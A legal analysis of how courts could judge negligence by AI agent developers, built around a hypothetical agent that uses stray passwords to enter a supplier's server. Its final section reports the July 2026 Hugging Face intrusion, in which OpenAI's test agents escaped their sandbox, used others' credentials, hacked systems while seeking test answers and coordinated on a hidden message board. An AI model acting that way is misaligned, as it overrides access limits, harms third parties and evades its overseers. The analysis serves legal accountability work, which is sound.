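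Diamantis answers that the standard becomes stricter as AI improves. If the other agents all installed the check and their rate fell to 0.2, the combined rate would fall to 0.85 and the office agent would fail. But some firm has to install the check first, and under this test it has little reason to do so. In 1928, a tug no worse than the average tug would have passed a similar test even without a radio.

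The result also depends on which people the court includes in the comparison. Suppose 120 of the 200 human incidents came from clerks who were deliberately snooping. If the court excluded those incidents and the number of human tasks barely changed, the combined rate would fall to 0.95 and the office agent would fail. For a duty to follow the law, the honest clerk is the better comparison, because a business that buys an agent doesn't need to reproduce the dishonesty of its worst employees. But someone would then have to work out how many human incidents were deliberate, and nobody has a reliable count even of how often clerks use passwords they shouldn't.

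### The driverless-car comparison

The best-developed comparison between people and AI concerns driving. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have been in over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 for human drivers. These totals include crashes that were another driver's fault.

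Waymo's method addresses the same counting problems. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of Waymo's reportable crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Most human crash data leave out such minor bumps, so Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments.

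NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so underreporting by humans cannot have inflated the reduction it found in those injuries.

The human benchmark also varies by location. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. A national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Similarly, the office agent's maker should compare an agent that works mainly for law firms with clerks at law firms.

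The overall reduction also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169 expected. To address such differences, Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring both a roughly tenfold improvement overall and performance no worse than human driving in each set of conditions the maker designed the car for. The second requirement would be useful for office agents, because an excellent record with invoices could otherwise hide a bad one with logins.

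People also disagree about which drivers to use as the benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk or distracted. It has also studied how an unimpaired, attentive driver would avoid a collision, but says this is hard to turn into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "competent and careful" human driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* considers holding driverless cars to the standard of a professional, such as a bus driver near a school, but objects that this relies on a notion of reasonableness that nobody has worked out for machines.

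Waymo says its comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Before releasing new software, the company relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A person injured by a Waymo car could accept all the crash figures and still argue that the company should have fixed the fault that caused the crash.

AI agents have no comparable record. There is no agreed definition of an incident for an agent, or a unit of use as simple as a mile. The office agent's maker has no general obligation to report every stray login, and reporting laws for AI mostly concern much more serious events. There are also no police records showing how often human clerks make the same mistakes. Waymo runs its own cars and collects data from their sensors, whereas thousands of businesses may run the office agent with different permissions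 and keep the logs themselves. Insurers might eventually collect better data from their customers, but Lawfare reports that it is not yet clear whether they can.

### When courts admit other incidents

The supplier will also want the jury to hear about the other intrusions. American courts generally exclude such evidence unless the party offering it shows "substantial similarity" between the other incidents and the one in dispute. How similar they must be depends on what the party is trying to prove.

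In the D.C. Circuit's *Exum v. General Electric Company* (1987), a 19-year-old restaurant worker was pouring hot grease from a fryer through a filter when his asthma inhaler fell out of his pocket into the grease. The grease exploded and burned him. He offered about 15 files on other young workers who had been burned while filtering grease from the same model, and the trial judge excluded all of them. Only one of those workers had dropped something into the grease, and that accident happened after Exum's.

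The appeals court held that the judge should have admitted at least some of this evidence. Incidents offered to prove that a product is dangerous must closely resemble the claimant's, but those offered to prove notice, meaning that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger, need only be of a kind that should have warned the manufacturer. Arkansas courts draw the same distinction. The later accident could not have warned General Electric, but it could still help show that the fryer was dangerous. The court added that similar incidents help a jury weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution, in this case a siphon that cost less than $100.

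Suppose the office agent entered the supplier's server at the end of June. About 50 of the year's intrusions happened before then and about 50 after. Intrusions that closely resemble the one on the supplier's server can help prove danger whenever they happened, but only the earlier ones can prove notice. If the firm was catching 25 per cent of intrusions, it actually knew of only about a dozen of the earlier ones. To show that the firm should have known of the rest, the supplier would need evidence that reasonable monitoring would have found them.

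The rule makes it hard to use a total number of incidents as evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, one theory was that, after so many fatal crashes, Tesla should not have let drivers turn on Autopilot where it wasn't designed to work, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). But the judge had asked for details of each earlier crash, including the date, the model of car and any differences in the software. The Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) admitted only three of the crashes, because the claimants had described the others too generally to establish that they were similar enough.

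In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge admitted evidence of three other crashes. One driver was watching a film, one was asleep, and one was distracted for an unknown reason. Tesla objected that the driver in *Benavides* was reaching for something he had dropped and had his foot on the accelerator. The judge replied that all four drivers had been distracted while using Autopilot, and that the jury could decide how much the differences mattered. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla. After the trial, Tesla complained about the evidence of other crashes, but the judge upheld the verdict.

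*Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. Crosby* sets out Georgia's rule that the incidents must have similar causes. The decision cites an earlier case in which a trial judge wrongly admitted a manufacturer's figures on returned tyres without proof of such similarity. An incident rate has the same weakness if it combines different faults. For example, the agent might have entered 70 systems with stray passwords and 30 through browser sessions left open. A supplier whose server it entered with a stray password should then rely on the 70 password incidents.

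The supplier has an advantage over someone suing a carmaker because every copy of an agent running the same version uses the same model, and detailed logs can record which password the agent used, where it found it and what it had been asked to do. The firm will reply that its customers gave the agent different instructions and permissions, and that some of the intrusions involved an older version. Those differences matter less when the intrusions are used to show that the firm had notice of the problem. An intrusion by the March version is a good warning about the June version unless the firm fixed the fault in between.

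### A single intrusion and a low rate

Jurors may reach a conclusion without an incident rate. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. But an agent with the permission check would still commit about 20 intrusions a year, so a firm that had installed the check and a firm that had not would almost certainly both have victims by the end of the year. The existence of a victim therefore cannot show which firm was careless.

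The court can learn much more from the details of the intrusion. If the log shows that the agent used a stray password that the check would have blocked, the supplier can allege a specific omission.

A low rate does not prove care either. The office agent causes half as many incidents per task as people do, yet its maker was negligent in omitting the check. A low rate can, however, limit how much the firm should spend on further precautions. If the agent committed one intrusion a year, the expected loss would be $40,000, and the firm could reasonably reject any precaution that cost more than that. It still could not reasonably refuse a $500 repair that would have prevented the intrusion.

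## Getting the evidence before a court

The supplier wants to show the jury that the maker of the office agent never tested how the agent behaved when it could access stray passwords, or that the maker did test this and ignored the result. Almost everything that could prove either claim is in the maker's files.

### What the supplier can demand

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the supplier may ask for anything that is relevant to its claim, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Its $40,000 claim might well go to a state court, because federal courts hear ordinary negligence claims between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, but many states have modelled their rules on the federal ones.

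The supplier must file a plausible complaint before it sees any of the firm's records. A bare allegation that the firm trained its agent carelessly might not survive a motion to dismiss. The supplier would do better to allege that the agent used a password from an old email and that a rival already sells a check that would have blocked that use.

The supplier should then ask for the log of the intrusion. Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorised task. A useful log records the business's instruction, the steps the agent divided the job into, each tool it used and any approval it received. The supplier also needs the test and red-team reports, including those for tests the firm abandoned, and the risk assessments with their drafts. The record of the release decision matters most, because it may show who approved the agent, what they had read and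 which precautions they turned down. The firm should preserve the version of the agent that broke in so the supplier's expert can test it.

Leading developers do keep records of this kind. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that a risk report by Anthropic relied on internal evaluation suites, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used its models. But the business that deployed the agent may have the logs, and an outside red team may have its own notes, so the supplier may have to subpoena both.

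Proportionality could defeat much of this request. If collecting and reviewing the records would cost the firm $300,000, a judge may refuse most of it in a $40,000 case. The same request would look reasonable if all 100 of the year's victims sued together for $4 million. Under Rule 26, judges must also consider which side has access to the information, which helps the supplier.

In higher-stakes cases, courts have ordered AI companies to produce very large numbers of logs. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade its users' privacy.

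### Trade secrets and METR's redacted report

The firm will object that its test methods and training records are trade secrets. American law does not protect trade secrets absolutely from discovery. A judge can issue a protective order, which might let only the supplier's lawyers and experts see the documents, or require the experts to inspect them on a computer at the firm's offices.

Without a court order, the public can miss much of the evidence about an AI company, even when an outside reviewer has seen it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public, and METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish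 its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing material, and Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December 2026. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

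METR's experience also shows why a claimant should ask for more than the published version of a risk assessment. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both versions would help a jury decide what a developer knew.

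Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. The research-speed assessment involved commercial secrets much more directly than a test of stray passwords would.

A litigant could not withhold evidence and still rely on an expert's interpretation of it. Under the federal rules, an expert hired to testify must disclose the facts or data they considered. If the office agent's maker hired a reviewer and then withheld most of what the reviewer had seen, the judge would probably exclude the reviewer's opinion. Even with full access, the parties could still dispute what the evidence shows. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the supplier would still need its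 own expert.

### Privilege and data-breach reports

Privilege is a stronger barrier than trade secrecy because it can keep a document from the other side altogether. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepared because they expected litigation. A court may still order disclosure of factual material in those documents if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. The firm may withhold its lawyer's memo about the intrusion, but if the supplier asks how many intrusions the firm knew about, the firm has to answer.

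Courts have drawn these lines mostly in lawsuits over stolen personal data. After a breach in 2019 that affected about 100 million Americans, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. Mandiant already worked for the bank under a contract for much the same services. The bank shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In *In re Capital One* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even if it had expected no lawsuits.

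After a data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for business purposes and another to inform its lawyers. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the documents from the lawyers' investigation. The law firm Clark Hill claimed to have run two investigations as well after hackers stole a client's files. But in 2021 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., found no sign that the supposed business investigation had produced its own findings, and ordered the firm to disclose the report it had called privileged.

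On this reasoning, the office agent's maker would have trouble protecting its pre-release test scores and red-team reports from disclosure. A developer tests its agent to decide whether the product is ready, and would do so even if nobody sued. The maker could more easily protect an investigation that its lawyers ordered after the supplier complained, as long as it also ran an ordinary investigation whose results the supplier could see.

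### A test score under Rule 702

Evidence the supplier has obtained may still not reach the jury. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony.

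The same score can pass or fail this test depending on what the expert concludes from it. Suppose the firm's expert relies on 3,000 test tasks without an intrusion. Those data support her opinion if she says that the agent's intrusion rate on such tasks is probably below one in 1,000. But the judge should exclude her opinion if she says that the rate is below one in 213,000 and that the permission check was therefore not worth buying, because she would need about 640,000 tasks without an intrusion to support that claim with the same confidence. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

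The supplier's expert faces the same limit if he uses 20 failures in 100 tests with stray passwords to predict how often real tasks end in an intrusion. If he ran the tests in September on a version the firm released in August, he must explain why the results apply to the version that entered the supplier's server in June.

The supplier can avoid part of this dispute by offering the firm's own test report to show that the firm had been warned. Hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts, is usually inadmissible, but a party's own statements are admissible against it. The supplier can therefore use the report without asking an expert to defend the test. If the firm offers its own good score, however, it would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records, and probably an expert to explain what the score means.

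Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts handling technical standards often worry less about whether a standard defines reasonable care than about whether it will help or mislead the jury. A benchmark score can also mislead, because a juror may be impressed to hear that an agent was "99.9 per cent compliant" without considering how many tasks it performs.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

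Sometimes a party offers an AI system's output without expert testimony to support it. A clerk might testify that he asked a chatbot whether the office agent's login was authorised and that it answered no. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no existing rule squarely prevents a non-expert from giving such testimony.

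A proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such output. The federal judiciary published a draft in August 2025. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence, but decided to consult technical experts before proceeding. The rule is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

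The rule would have covered less of the supplier's evidence than its name suggests, because a log of which password the agent used records an event, and a computer's count of such events is not an opinion. The rule would matter more for a score from another AI system, such as a verdict that a login was unlawful.

Even so, the committee's draft commentary is a good checklist for any benchmark. According to Furman, it would have judges ask whether the process has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it and the other side has had access to it, and whether the records allow someone to reproduce or audit the result. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the draft would still let a party rely on validation studies that show a low error rate. An AI judge that agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of obvious forgeries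 would still have to be tested on doubtful logins before a party could rely on it for those.

### Repairs after the intrusion

Suppose the firm installs the permission check in July, a few weeks after the intrusion. The supplier would want to tell the jury about it, but Rule 407 doesn't let a party prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the harm less likely. The rule exists partly so that firms won't put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

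A court may admit the same evidence for other purposes. If the firm's chief engineer testifies that no check could have worked without ruining the product, the supplier can use the July update to show that one was feasible. The firm can avoid this by conceding that the check was feasible and arguing only that it was not worth its cost. The supplier can also use the update to contradict a witness, though judges try to limit that exception so that it does not defeat the rule.

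Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm in dispute, so timing matters a great deal for a product that changes every few weeks. If the firm had installed the check for its largest customers in May, before the June intrusion on the supplier's server, the supplier could use that fact freely. Likewise, if an intrusion occurred in August through a customer that still lacked the check, the victim could use the July update. Most courts also admit evidence of repairs by someone other than the defendant, so the supplier could tell the jury that the business switched off outside logins the next day.

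The rule often does not protect the investigation that led to the repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of tests that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because a test does not in itself make anything safer. If the firm re-ran its agent in July with 100 stray passwords within reach and the agent used 20 of them, the supplier could offer that result as evidence unless privilege covered it. The jury would still not hear about the update that followed.

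### When an intrusion speaks for itself

The supplier has the burden of proving breach, so it must persuade the jury that the firm was more likely than not careless. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the supplier loses. The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") sometimes helps a claimant who cannot say exactly what the defendant did wrong. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show how it had happened, but the court held that barrels do not ordinarily fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and left it to the warehouse owner to explain the accident.

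The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lets a jury infer negligence when the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because of the negligence of a class of actors to which the defendant belongs. For AI agents, that depends on how many developers are careless. Suppose every office agent commits 100 intrusions a year without the permission check and 20 with it, and that all the agents do the same amount of work. If a fraction q of them lack the check, the share of all intrusions that carelessness causes is

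80q / (20 + 80q)

If one agent in ten lacks the check, a careful firm would have avoided 29 per cent of the intrusions, so any given intrusion would probably have happened to a careful firm too. If half of the agents lack it, the share is 67 per cent. An intrusion is more likely than not to result from negligence only if more than a quarter of the agents lack the check.

The doctrine is therefore weakest when most developers are careful and the defendant is the exception. The supplier would then have better evidence anyway, because it could point to the rivals that had installed the check. Many states also require that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and the firm will reply that the business chose the agent's permissions.

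### Missing logs

If the firm deleted the log of the intrusion, the supplier may have lost its only evidence of what the agent did. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect litigation. If it fails to do so and the lost records cannot be restored, the judge may order whatever is necessary to cure the harm to the other side, such as letting it present evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

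Under the rule, a firm that automatically erases logs after 30 days has usually done nothing wrong if the supplier does not discover the June intrusion until September. The rule also does not cover a firm that never kept logs. In that case, the supplier could argue that a careful developer would have kept them, but it would then have to show that the lack of logs contributed to the intrusion, perhaps because logs would have revealed earlier intrusions in time to prevent this one. A prompt letter asking the firm to preserve its records may therefore be very useful to the supplier.

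*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that records may survive even when a company cannot produce them. According to a 2025 *Washington Post* report, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash. An expert for the claimants then recovered the data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

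Most of Europe has no American-style discovery, so the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives claimants a narrower right to obtain evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form the claimant can understand, which would help when the evidence consists of millions of lines of logs.

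The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

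The supplier could use none of this because it is a business. If the office agent had instead entered a woman's personal storage account and destroyed her family photographs, she could use the directive, which covers the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. If the agent's maker defied an order to produce the log, the court would have to presume that the agent was defective. An American judge may also treat a fact as established when a party disobeys a discovery order, but can choose a different sanction. If the maker had never kept a log, it would have nothing to disclose, and the woman would probably have to rely on the directive's presumption for complex cases.

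The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass laws implementing it. An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless a substantial update in effect makes it a new product. If a country misses the deadline, the woman cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. She would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

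These presumptions also concern defects, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues' duty concerns care. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was closer to their duty. It would have let courts presume that a defendant who refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

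### Judging the decision after the harm

Unlike the firm when it released the agent, the jury will know that the agent went on to break into the supplier's server. People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight bias on judgments of negligence. One group of participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. Another group read parallel evidence, presented as a trial after the flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. In the first group, 24 per cent thought the precaution was needed, but 57 per cent of the second found the city negligent. The participants were not a real jury and did not hear live witnesses, but the gap is large enough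 to concern any developer whose release decision was defensible.

A warning from the judge may not help much. In the same experiment, a third group read an instruction meant to counter the bias, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group that had no warning. *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments* (Stallard and Worthington, 1998) reported more success when a defence lawyer urged mock jurors not to second-guess the decision based on what they now knew.

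Having people consider other possible outcomes also seems to reduce hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned the correct diagnosis and then estimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might have been right. The office agent's maker could apply this method by asking its expert to explain, using only documents from before the release, why a careful engineer in March might have expected few intrusions.

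Some rules of evidence already limit the problem. Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, argues that courts compensate for hindsight bias when they exclude evidence of later repairs and when they defer to standards that existed before the accident. A dated risk assessment could also help counter the bias, provided the jury doesn't punish the firm for having weighed costs against harm. Another option is to hold the trial in two stages, with the jury deciding whether the firm was careless before it hears how much the supplier lost. That would keep the size of the loss from influencing the verdict on breach, but the jurors would still know that something had gone wrong.

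### Whether discoverable tests discourage testing

A firm that tests its agent creates evidence against itself, so the usual argument for protecting test results is that firms will otherwise test less. The running example shows when this is likely to be true.

Suppose the firm has never tested its agent with stray passwords, and the permission check would have stopped 80 intrusions a year. If breach is so hard to prove that only one in ten victims wins, the firm pays $320,000 a year. If it tested the agent, found the fault and installed the check, it would bear a burden of up to $1.5 million. If it tested but did nothing, and the test report allowed all 80 victims to win, it would pay $3.2 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not test.

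Privilege would remove the firm's reason to avoid the test but would give it no reason to act on the result. If the report were privileged, victims would still win only one case in ten, and paying them $320,000 would still be cheaper than installing the check. The firm would do better to test and repair only if victims of an untested agent won more than about 47 per cent of these cases ($1.5 million divided by $3.2 million). How courts treat firms that never tested therefore matters at least as much as whether they grant privilege to other firms' test reports.

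A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The company asked the court to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis. The court refused to extend one to routine pre-accident safety reviews, because companies have many reasons to carry them out even without a privilege, including the risk of a lawsuit if they don't.

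The best evidence of how fear of discovery changes behavior comes from data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the client's staff, and kept the findings from most of the people who could have used them. Some investigators wrote no report, so that there would be none for a court to order the company to hand over.

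Both sides can use this evidence. It supports the claim that fear of discovery suppresses honest analysis, but much of the damage came from the steps companies took to qualify for privilege. In *Capital One*, the court counted wide circulation against the bank, so a report is safest from disclosure when hardly anyone reads it. If the office agent's maker followed the same advice, the engineers who could install the permission check might never learn why their agent needed one. However, the interviews concern investigations after a breach. They are weaker evidence about whether companies avoid testing a product before release, when testing is more useful because the developer can still change the product.

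Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a compromise that would protect the analysis whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, but require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and findings. American law already makes a similar distinction for plane crashes. Claimants suing for damages can use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about probable cause.

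For the office agent, the firm would have to hand over its logs, raw test results, incident counts and the dates on which managers received them, but it could withhold its engineers' written speculation about what had gone wrong. The supplier could still prove that the firm knew of 20 failures in 100 tests and released the agent anyway. It could not use a memo in which an engineer called the release reckless, and would have to pay its own expert to give that opinion.

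## The tests applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, real AI agents did roughly what the invented office agent does. They found other people's login credentials and used them to enter, without permission, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Nonprofit groups have since brought two lawsuits, but neither includes a negligence claim, so neither directly raises the question of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

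### What the two companies have said

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

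On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The agents were supposed to work in a test environment that kept them off the internet, but they reached it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to the test, they compromised parts of the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents' activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without the safeguards in customers' versions.

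OpenAI also let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An incident rate would depend on whether this counts as one intrusion or 700, and the 700 were not independent events because the agents shared what they found.

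### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI admits that its staff saw several warning signs before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI says happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during a security test; the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
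| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet the technical report shows that staff had already traced the June alert to agents using the service as a message board. This finding apparently had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

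The leaders' ignorance would not help OpenAI much in a negligence case, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn while doing their jobs. It would matter more if a claimant wanted punitive damages, because California usually requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault.

The same report says that on 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it does not say when its staff first learned of it. If anyone at OpenAI knew in May, the company could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable that its agents would use strangers' credentials on that site. If OpenAI discovered the incident only while investigating in July, the incident shows what better monitoring might have found.

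Outside critics draw harsher conclusions from the same events. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over what *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". That allegation overstates the admitted facts, since OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts and its staff responded to them. A claimant would do better to argue that the response was inadequate.

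### The September and November lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI has admitted to the warnings but not to this allegation, and a spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

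LASST wants a court order against further intrusions and asks for no damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, as saying that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million of computing power to cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

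Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court on 12 November, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. It also quotes the companies' executives on the dangers of AI. The plaintiffs want the court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November. LASST's case has no reported ruling either.

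### Why neither suit pleads negligence

Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party ask a court to stop a business practice that violates another law. LASST says OpenAI violated the state's computer-crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing such access. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue for damages under that statute, so Hugging Face could sue under it directly, but LASST has to rely on the Unfair Competition Law.

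This route lets LASST avoid proving most of what a negligence case requires. LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care, say what a careful developer would have done on 27 June, show that a particular precaution would have prevented the intrusion, or quantify Hugging Face's loss.

LASST must have lost money or property of its own, and it points to dozens of staff hours diverted to briefing regulators and others about the intrusion. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time is enough if the organisation spent it countering the challenged practice rather than preparing to sue. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work.

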